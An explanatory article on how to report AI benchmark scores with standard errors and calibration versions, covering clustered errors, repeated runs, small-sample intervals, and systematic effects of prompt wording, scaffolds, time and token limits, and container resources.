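# Standard errors and calibration dates in the reporting of AI benchmark scores

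## What does a single benchmark number leave out?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a method for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The result is usually one number, such as the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, buyers compare them, and safety researchers use them to judge whether a model has a dangerous ability.

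A benchmark score is an estimate with a margin of error. It also depends on the version of the benchmark, which people revise over time by correcting wrong answers, replacing software and refitting scales. A score therefore needs to be accompanied by its standard error and the date and version of the calibration behind it. Many published scores have neither. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026), a survey of the available statistical methods, concludes that the tools already exist and that evaluators have adopted them unevenly.

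Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, and each model gets one attempt at each item, marked right or wrong. Model A gets 146 right (73%) and Model B gets 140 right (70%). These scores alone don't establish that A is the better model. The gap may be noise, in which case B could easily come out ahead on another 200 items of the same kind. The test may also have changed between the two runs. If B took it in March and A in September, someone may have corrected the answers or allowed more time in between. These two problems need separate remedies, because adding items would not reveal that the answers had changed.

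### The parts of the instrument

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes automated benchmarks as "a common measurement instrument". Like other instruments, a benchmark has parts, and changing any of them can change a model's score even when the model stays the same.

The *items* are the individual questions or tasks. The *answer key* records what counts as correct, such as a letter for a multiple-choice question, a set of software tests for a programming task, or a list of criteria for an essay. The *harness* is the software that presents the items to a model, gives it tools, sets its limits, and records its answers. The *grader* is the program, person, or AI model that decides whether an answer counts as a success.

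A benchmark score can reflect faults in the tasks or the grader. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a flight-booking task in which the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. Its solution served the customer better than the expected one but failed the item as written. The guide also cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks for AI agents. If an item asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the grader checks only one location, a model can write a working script and still fail. Anthropic advises suspecting the item first when a leading model fails it on every one of many attempts.

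Grading programs are fast, cheap and consistent, but they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. AI graders can handle free-form answers, but they may judge the same answer differently if they grade it twice, and evaluators have to check them against human experts. Human grading is slow and expensive.

An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools. It needs a second kind of harness, the software that lets the model act as an agent. As Anthropic points out, the score then measures the model and that software together.

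Some benchmarks also have a *fitted scale*. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that a model is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. A model's ECI score depends on other models' scores as well as its own, and its time horizon depends partly on estimates of how long people take to do each task. New data of either kind can change a model's position on the scale even if nobody has retested the model.

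*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) expresses a benchmark score as S(F; B, Π, T, C), where F is the method under test, B the construction of the benchmark, Π the evaluation protocol, T the procedure for selecting and tuning the method, and C the resources it may use. Reports of a headline figure such as 73% usually give only F and the name of B. Without Π, T and C, two comparisons that look identical may be unequal.

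### The score and the quantity it estimates

Model A's 73% is its score on 200 particular items on one occasion. Readers generally want to know something broader, which could mean more than one thing. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance across the wider population of similar questions. Even benchmark accuracy has to be estimated, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

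Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) favors the broader quantity, which it defines as the average score over an unseen "question universe" from which the benchmark's items are imagined to be drawn. This universe is a convenient fiction, because benchmark authors write or collect their items rather than drawing them at random from a list of all possible questions. But the average over it captures what people usually mean when they call one model better at chemistry than another.

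NIST lets evaluators report either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy and asks only that they state which. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a wider margin of error because they have to allow for chance in which questions were included in the test. NIST compared 22 models on three benchmarks and noted that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

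Three statistical terms describe that margin. A *standard deviation* measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average.

The *standard error* of model A's score is the standard deviation of the scores A would get on many freshly written 200-item tests of the same kind. In practice, statisticians estimate it from the one test they have. It measures how much A's average score is likely to vary from test to test, and it shrinks as independent items are added. People often confuse it with the standard deviation of the individual answers, which measures how much A's results vary from item to item and doesn't shrink when the test is longer.

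A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the score, built by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. For a score like A's, it extends about two standard errors to either side. The 95% is the method's success rate over many tests, not the probability that this particular range contains the true value. A range with that probability is a *credible interval*, which comes from Bayesian analysis, where the statistician starts from stated prior assumptions and updates them with the data.

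The error discussed so far varies from one repetition to the next. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (International Organization of Legal Metrology [OIML], 2012), the standard dictionary of measurement science, distinguishes this *random error*, which varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, from *systematic error*, which stays constant or varies predictably. If the answer key marks ten correct answers as wrong, every repetition with that key will contain the same fault, and the scores may agree closely while all of them are too low. To find such a fault, somebody has to compare the instrument with something outside it.

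### Calibration

Metrologists call that comparison "calibration" and define it in two steps. First, they compare the instrument's readings with reference standards of known value, and record the relation along with the uncertainty of both the readings and the standards. Then they use that relation to convert later readings into results. For example, a technician might place a certified 100-gram weight on a laboratory balance and get a reading of 100.2 grams. The technician records the discrepancy, its uncertainty and the date on a certificate, and anyone who later weighs something of similar mass on that balance can subtract 0.2 grams.

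Calibration certificates are dated because instruments drift, so a certificate from last month supports today's reading better than one from ten years ago. Under the OIML vocabulary, a result has *traceability* if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, and the description of that reference must include when it was used in the chain. Uncertainty grows with every link. The vocabulary also includes a warning that traceability does not guarantee adequate precision or the absence of mistakes.

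The dictionary of measurement terms also has versions. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which writes it, decided in January 2026 to put a fourth edition to a six-month vote, according to the minutes of its *28th Meeting* (2026). The draft kept the old definition of "measurement uncertainty" because the committee's working groups had not agreed on a new one.

AI evaluators use reference cases because reasoning ability has no physical standard like the 100-gram weight used to check a balance. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a working answer that passes every grader, to prove that the task is solvable and the graders work. Grades from human experts can serve as the reference for an AI grader, and models with known results serve a similar purpose on a fitted scale.

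These references are much weaker than a metrologist's. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that AI evaluation "has little in the way of metrology" and produces results that often cannot be compared. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of safety tests, whose scores often change with the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), the wording of the prompt, or the version of the evaluator.

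Some newer work reports more about the precision of its measurements. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which concerns changes in how models tend to behave, measures the noise from its grader by scoring the same replies twice. It also reports the smallest change the instrument would detect 80% of the time.

In AI research, "calibration" also has another, probably more familiar meaning, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives many answers with 80% confidence each, it is well calibrated in this sense when about 80% of them are right. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) uses the word this way. It recommends checking the match with reliability diagrams, which plot stated confidence against actual accuracy, and with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability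 and the outcome. This kind of calibration is a property of the model, whereas the metrologist's is a property of the test, so a test can be well calibrated even when the model it measures is overconfident.

The same paper also recommends keeping an audit set, which is close to the metrologist's practice. Researchers keep a fixed sample of items with known properties and rerun it whenever the provider, model version or settings change.

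The glossary of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) lists further senses of "calibration" used in educational testing: relating scores on tests of different reliability, training human scorers to agree, and estimating the parameters of items in item response theory. This theory is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together, from which items each test-taker answers correctly. The third sense is the relevant one for fitted scales.

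### Vintages

Statistics offices estimate a quarter's economic output, then revise the figure as fuller information comes in, sometimes years later. Economists call each dated release a *vintage*. *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (1999), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes vintages as "snapshots" of the data available at the time and checks whether the findings of well-known studies hold when one vintage is replaced with another.

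Old vintages easily disappear, because each new release replaces the last. The St. Louis Fed's *Archival FRED*, known as ALFRED, is a database that preserves them, so that researchers can reproduce earlier work and judge past policy by the figures that officials had in front of them. The FRED Blog's *FRED's archival data service has turned 20* (2026) gives examples of why figures change:

- On January 6, 2021, a release of the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index contained a spike of 300%. It was an error, and a correction followed the next day.
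- In November 2021 the property website Realtor.com changed how it reported the number of houses for sale.
- Between 1991 and 2023, US real GDP went through eight comprehensive updates to bring it into line with best measurement practice.

Correcting a benchmark's answer key, changing its harness or grader, or refitting its scale is much like revising an official statistic. The analogy is imperfect because a statistics office that revises its GDP figure for 1998 is still trying to measure output in 1998, while maintainers who replace half of a benchmark's items may end up measuring a somewhat different ability under the old name.

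Together, the two ideas give a *calibration vintage*, the date and version of the items, reference data and fitted parameters needed to interpret a score. This is not an established term in AI evaluation, but parts of the practice exist under other names. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to report results with standard errors or intervals. It also advises them to number the versions of an evaluation so that anyone can trace a result to the version that produced it. In the suggested scheme, the first number changes with a significant redesign, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes.

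*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats each version of a benchmark's methodology as a separate item in its statistical model. It infers the versions from the published scores. A new version begins when more than half of the models present in two consecutive captures of the results have changed score and the median change is at least one percentage point. The rule is a sensible way to catch large revisions, but it will miss a correction that affects only a few models.

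For models A and B, the vintage would cover the version of the 200 items and their answer key, and the date of that version. A careful report would also identify the harness and the grader. If all of these match, the reader can stop worrying that the tests differed and ask whether a three-point gap could be due to chance.

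## How is the standard error of one score calculated?

Chance affects a benchmark score in two ways. The test could have contained different items, and the model could have answered the same items differently on another run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas that cover both, and much current practice follows them. Miller works at Anthropic, and this is the technical paper behind the company's idea of a question universe, from which a benchmark's items are treated as a random sample.

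### The basic formula

Let n be the number of items, sᵢ the model's score on item i, and s̄ the average of those scores. The standard error (SE) is then

SE = √( [Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1)] / n )

The part in square brackets is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the item scores. Dividing it by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. This multiplier comes from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws follows a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution even when the individual draws don't.

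If each answer is simply right or wrong, the formula reduces to the binomial one, where p is the fraction correct:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Model B got 70% of 200 items right, so its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 63.6% to 76.4%. Model A's 73% is well inside that range, although a proper test of the gap would compare the two models item by item.

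The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many items. Halving B's standard error to 1.6 points would take 800 items, and reducing it to one point would take 2,100.

The binomial formula is wrong for items that allow partial credit. If B had scored 0.7 on every item, its item scores would not vary, so the general formula would give a standard error of zero, but the binomial formula would still give 3.2 points. Miller found this mistake in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, which used the binomial formula even for fractional scores. The mistake makes the report's intervals too wide, so they overstate the uncertainty.

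### Items that come in groups

Both formulas assume that the items are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about the same passage. If a model misreads the passage, it may get all of those questions wrong, so five questions on one passage carry less information than five questions on separate passages.

Statisticians call such a group a *cluster*, and they measure the resemblance within it by the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ. This is 0 if success on one item does not predict success on the others in its cluster, and 1 if the model always gets either all or none of a cluster's items right. If every cluster has m items, the variance of the score is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

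Suppose B's 200 items consist of 40 passages with five items each, and the correlation between items on the same passage is 0.3. This multiplies the variance by 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 2.2, which raises it from 3.2 to 4.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%. The test is as precise as one with 91 independent items. With a correlation of 1, it would be only as precise as one with 40 independent items, one for each passage.

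Evaluators don't need to know ρ in advance. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences that estimates the effect from the results themselves:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. If items in a cluster tend to score above or below the average together, the products of their deviations are positive on average and the standard error grows. If their scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

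The correction can be large. Miller applied it to Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones would have. On MGSM, which has 250 grade-school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. That implies an intra-cluster correlation of about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the example above is realistic. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the standard error rose by just 10%.

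### What repeated runs can reduce

Many evaluators run a model several times on each item and average the results. How much this helps depends on where the variance comes from. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

Variance = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n

Between-item variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs between items. Within-item variance measures how much its results on the same item differ between runs. K is the number of runs per item. Extra runs reduce only the within-item contribution to the standard error, while extra items reduce both contributions.

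Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much of the variation comes from inconsistent answers to the same question and how much from differences between questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's 2026 publication on statistical models, compares two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One has word problems about simple tables, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. Repeated runs would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score.

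A single run is not enough to determine how much of the variance comes from the choice of items and how much from randomness in the model's answers. B's 70% could come from a model that always solves the same 140 items, or from one with a 70% chance on every item. The binomial formula gives 3.2 points in both cases. Repeating the run would not reduce the standard error in the first case, but could shrink it almost to zero in the second.

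In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items. Two runs per item cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Measurements on real programming problems are less encouraging. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little within-item variance to remove. Even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the one that gained most.

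These limits apply to one benchmark at a fairly low *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Repetition would be more useful at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty.

For Zhou and colleagues' median model, differences between items accounted for about 74% of the variance in a single run. If the same were true of B, five runs per item would reduce its standard error from 3.2 to 2.9 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it to 2.8. Five runs on 200 items require 1,000 answers, and collecting the same number of answers from 1,000 different items would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points.

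New items can cost much more than new runs because somebody has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating runs on their benchmark becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and that five runs per problem is the best choice when a problem costs about 88 times as much. They still recommend two or three runs in a pilot, mainly so that evaluators can estimate the two parts of the variance.

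Five runs on one item form a cluster, usually a highly correlated one. A common mistake is to pool all the runs and treat them as separate items. For B, this means putting n = 1,000 into the binomial formula, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 2.9. Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals for performance on new problems were about half as wide as the correct ones.

Miller describes another way to remove within-item variance for multiple-choice tests where the model answers immediately, without written reasoning. The evaluator uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct option as the item's score, which has the same effect as unlimited runs.

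Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce variance. In a true/false test where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer, so every item becomes a certain success or a certain failure. The within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance triples. The total variance for a single run stays the same, and repeating the run can no longer reduce it. The change can also shift the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% in another of Miller's examples.

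### The bootstrap

The *bootstrap* estimates a standard error by simulation. An evaluator draws 200 results at random from B's 200, with replacement, so that some results appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator records the average and repeats the process, say 10,000 times. The standard deviation of those averages is the bootstrap standard error, and the range that holds the middle 95% of them is a 95% confidence interval.

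For a simple average of right and wrong answers, the bootstrap gives the same 3.2 points as the formula. Miller therefore considers it unnecessary unless the statistic or the sampling scheme is complicated. The bootstrap is useful for scores that are not simple averages and for data with several layers.

Bootstrap resampling has to follow the structure of the data. If items share passages, the evaluator must draw whole passages, as the clustered bootstrap does in the Python library presented in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026). For repeated runs, Zhou and colleagues draw problems first, then runs within each chosen problem. A bootstrap that draws single answers from a pooled list repeats the pooling mistake.

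### Small benchmarks

With few items, both the normal-approximation interval (the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) and the bootstrap interval tend to be too narrow. Difficult, specialised tests often have few items. The 2024 version of the AIME mathematics competition has 15 problems, and MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, has 75.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured the problem with simulated benchmarks, for which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 sets in all. They then calculated the *coverage* of each kind of interval, which is the share of intervals that contain the true accuracy. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

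The normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their nominal coverage on small sets and came closer to it as the number of items grew. The size of the shortfall follows from the simulation's design, which spread true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1. Under that design, a nominal 95% normal-approximation interval contains the true value about 77% of the time with ten items and about 50% with three.

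Perfect and zero scores cause much of this shortfall in coverage. If a model gets every item right, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. The bootstrap fails in the same way, since every resample of a perfect record is also perfect. In the simulation, perfect or zero scores occur in half of the three-item sets, 18% of the ten-item sets and 2% of the hundred-item sets. The problem is smaller for models in the middle of the range. With ten items and a true accuracy of 50%, the normal-approximation interval contains the true value 89% of the time.

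Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives that stayed close to the target at every size. One is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. For each possible true accuracy θ, the evaluator calculates the standard error a score would have at that accuracy, √(θ(1 − θ)/n), and keeps θ if the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of it. The values kept form the interval. Because the standard error is calculated from θ instead of the observed score, it doesn't vanish when the score is perfect.

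The other is Bayesian. The evaluator starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S right answers and F wrong ones, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), and its middle 95% is a credible interval.

All three methods take a line or two of code. Their 95% intervals for three results are:

| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
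| 19 of 20 (95%) | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 14 of 20 (70%) | 49.9% to 90.1% | 48.1% to 85.5% | 47.8% to 85.4% |
| 140 of 200 (70%) | 63.6% to 76.4% | 63.3% to 75.9% | 63.3% to 75.9% |

The choice of method hardly changes the interval for B's actual result, in the last row. For a score of 19 out of 20, however, the normal approximation's interval includes impossible accuracies above 100% and excludes plausible ones below 85%.

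Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works when a benchmark has thousands of independent items, but they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests. A Bayesian interval depends on its starting assumption. However, when they deliberately chose assumptions that didn't match the simulated data, its coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal approximation's.

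Clustering makes small samples harder to handle. In a second simulation, with five items per cluster, even the clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every size. The clustered formula needs many clusters as well as many items, so it would be poorly suited to a test with 200 questions about four long documents.

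Later work supports the advice on single scores. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested a wider range of methods on 15 to 100 items, using both subsets of real benchmark results and invented data. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. Arawjo also prefers publishing intervals to standard errors, which makes sense for a small test because doubling the standard error of a score near 0% or 100% gives the wrong range.

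### Is a fixed benchmark a sample at all?

Some researchers argue that a benchmark score has no sampling error. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) argues this for language models that screen abstracts for systematic reviews, which are surveys of all the research on a question. If evaluators know the right decision and the model's decision for every abstract in a review, they have the whole population, and "the concept of sampling error is meaningless". By the same argument, B's score of 140 out of 200 has no sampling error, because the 200 items are the entire benchmark.

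The answer depends on whether the score is meant to estimate what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these items, or generalized accuracy, which is performance on items like them (see the previous section). For benchmark accuracy, the objection is largely correct. Another evaluation would use the same 200 items, so differences in difficulty between them add no uncertainty. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme case, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Its score on that benchmark will be exactly 50% every time, but for 200 items the binomial formula would still give a standard error of 3.5 points.

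Even on a fixed benchmark, though, most models vary from run to run. If 74% of B's variance is between items, as for the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study, its standard errors in percentage points are:

| Runs per item | Performance on these 200 items | Performance on items like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.8 |

So "meaningless" is too strong unless the model always gives the same answers or the evaluator has averaged very many runs. The table also shows that pooling five runs gives the wrong standard error for either purpose. The pooled figure of 1.4 points is about half the correct value for new items and about twice the correct value for the fixed set. Zhou and colleagues found errors of about that size in both directions.

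Ye considers the fixed set the right target when the benchmark itself is of interest, as in an audit of a particular bank of items. The wider population is the right target when the problems represent a broader class of tasks. Either target can apply in the screening example. A team counting the relevant abstracts a model missed in one finished review has the whole population, while a team choosing a model for its next review does not. *LLM4SCREENLIT* allows for confidence intervals in studies of variation across reviews.

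Most claims based on benchmark scores extend beyond the questions in the test. A safety evaluator, for example, wants to know how a model responds to dangerous requests that the test doesn't include. Such claims need the larger standard error. Hierarchical models can sometimes reduce it, but they require further assumptions.

A stronger version of the objection is that nobody drew the items at random. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public problems on LeetCode, and they admit that treating these as a random draw from a larger population is an idealisation. The standard error therefore applies to new items only to the extent that they resemble the old ones. This is a reason to describe the imagined population carefully, but it doesn't justify an interval that leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of items.

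According to Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, the error bars for MLE-bench, PaperBench and Terminal-Bench 2.0 include only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. OpenAI calculates intervals the same way in the system cards it publishes with new models, and warns that they may be too narrow. Messing advises readers to treat all such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

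## What uncertainty does that standard error miss?

The standard error covers only chance in the choice of items and in the model's answers. Model B's 70%, with its standard error of 3.2 points, came from one wording of the prompt, one set of tools, one time limit and one kind of machine. Other reasonable choices might have produced a different score, and the standard error doesn't include that variation.

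### Errors that averaging does not remove

Averaging more repeated runs reduces random error. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) measured this error with 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run.

Adding more items doesn't reduce systematic error. If the time limit is too short for some items that B could otherwise solve, B's score will be too low on every run. Testing B on 2,000 items instead of 200 would cut the standard error from 3.2 points to 1.0, but the narrower interval would still be centred too low. A faulty grader, a change of harness between versions, or a poor modelling choice in METR's time-horizon calculation can also shift the score in the same direction on every repetition.

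Whether an error is random or systematic can depend on how the evaluator schedules the runs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions that pass rates seem to fluctuate with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the model's responses, though the company has not measured this effect. The effect of traffic is a systematic error if an evaluator does all the runs on one busy afternoon, but becomes a random error if the evaluator spreads them over several days.

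Metrologists also classify uncertainty by how they estimate it. Their standard manual, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, calls an estimate *Type A* if it comes from statistical analysis of repeated readings, as the standard error does. A *Type B* estimate uses other information, such as a calibration certificate, earlier experiments or expert judgement. These types don't correspond to random and systematic error. An evaluator who tests a model with 20 different prompts can make a Type A estimate of the prompt's effect, even though that effect is systematic in any evaluation that uses only one prompt.

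Suppose earlier experiments suggest that the choice of machine could move B's score by up to three points in either direction, and that every value in this range is equally likely. The guide's rule is to divide the half-width of the range by √3, which gives a standard uncertainty of 1.73 points. If this is independent of the sampling error, the variances add:

√(3.24² + 1.73²) = 3.7 points

With 2,000 items the total falls to 2.0 points, and no number of items can bring it below 1.7.

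### Prompt wording

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. One AI model reworded each problem in about 20 ways, for example by making it more polite or setting it in an artist's studio. Another model discarded any version that no longer had the same answer. The model Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its score fell to 38.2% if a problem counted as solved only when Phi-4 got every wording right, and rose to 99.2% if one correct wording was enough.

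These figures are bounds, and they are much further apart than the scores from two typical wordings would be. If a model had an independent 95% chance of success on each of 20 wordings, it would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, but its expected score on any one wording would be 95%.

The average change in score from rewording is a better guide to the error in a normal evaluation. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) compares scores on original and paraphrased questions from ARC, a school science benchmark. Two models with about seven billion parameters scored 6 to 10 points lower on the paraphrases.

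Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the grader. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) covers seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates, and attributes much of the variation to rigid scoring methods that reject correct answers given in an unexpected form. Scores varied much less between prompts when an AI model graded the answers. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), paraphrasing the questions in six benchmarks left the ranking of models largely unchanged. Wording therefore seems to matter more for comparing a score with a fixed threshold than for ranking models given the same prompts.

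### Scaffolds and tools

The software that lets a model act as an agent is often called a *scaffold*. It controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and how often it can retry. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the same 642 programming tasks. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line, while the other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The percentages of tasks solved were:

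| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

Each score has a standard error of 0.6 to 1.4 points, so the differences for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are not much larger than chance would produce. Those two models also solved nearly every task, so a scaffold could have raised their scores only slightly.

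The effect can be far larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent, a scaffold for software engineering, and 34% with the leaderboard's generalist scaffold.

Public leaderboards are often a poor source for the typical size of the scaffold effect, because most models appear with only one scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which 93 of the 111 models appeared with only one. For a more reliable estimate, Bulut used the 35 runs in which every model appeared with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. Differences between models accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, differences between scaffolds for 14%, and particular pairings for 5%. The 95% interval for the scaffold's share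 ran from 2% to 39%, so even this estimate is rough.

Adding items does little to solve the problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, define the reliability of a model ranking as the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between models:

reliability = M / (M + I/nᵢ + S/nₛ + E/(nᵢnₛ))

M is the variance from those lasting differences. I is the variance from some models doing unusually well on particular items, S is the variance from some models doing unusually well with particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. With nᵢ items and nₛ scaffolds, I/nᵢ and E/(nᵢnₛ) approach zero as the number of items grows, but S/nₛ stays the same.

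Hardy and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks with only two or three scaffolds each. They calculated that even unlimited items would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

The same benchmarks ranked complete systems (a model plus a particular scaffold) with a reliability of at least 0.935. For a buyer choosing between finished products, the test should include the scaffold's contribution. That contribution becomes an error when someone credits the whole score to the model.

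### Time and token limits

A slow agent can fail a task that it would have solved with more time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because time ran out. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the Codex scaffold than with the Terminus-2 scaffold. Most of that gap disappeared when the limit was 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to five.

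Much of the scaffold's apparent effect was therefore an effect of speed under a time limit. An evaluator who estimated the two effects separately and added them would count some of the error twice.

Evaluators also limit tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran each task ten times per model and measured the average gain over a typical published budget:

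- On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, scores rose by 11.9 points as the budget went from 64,000 tokens to 5 million.
- On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, they rose by 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, although this result comes from only 12 problems.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, they rose by just 0.3 points between about 16 million and 30 million tokens.

These gains partly reflect repeated attempts. Models could submit many answers, and any correct one counted as a success. In half the runs, they also received feedback on whether each answer was right. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points.

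The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro also depends on the high starting point. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report states that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%.

Tight limits mostly push scores down, so a symmetrical "plus or minus" describes this error badly. In a test for dangerous abilities, a score that is too low could give false reassurance.

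### Machines and containers

Coding agents usually work inside a *container*, an isolated software environment with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting shut a container down as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended allowance, and the most generous had no limit. The model's success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the settings had no effect.

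Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the change in the success rate was within the margin of noise because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost four percentage points, while errors fell by only 1.6. The test had become easier because agents could use approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages.

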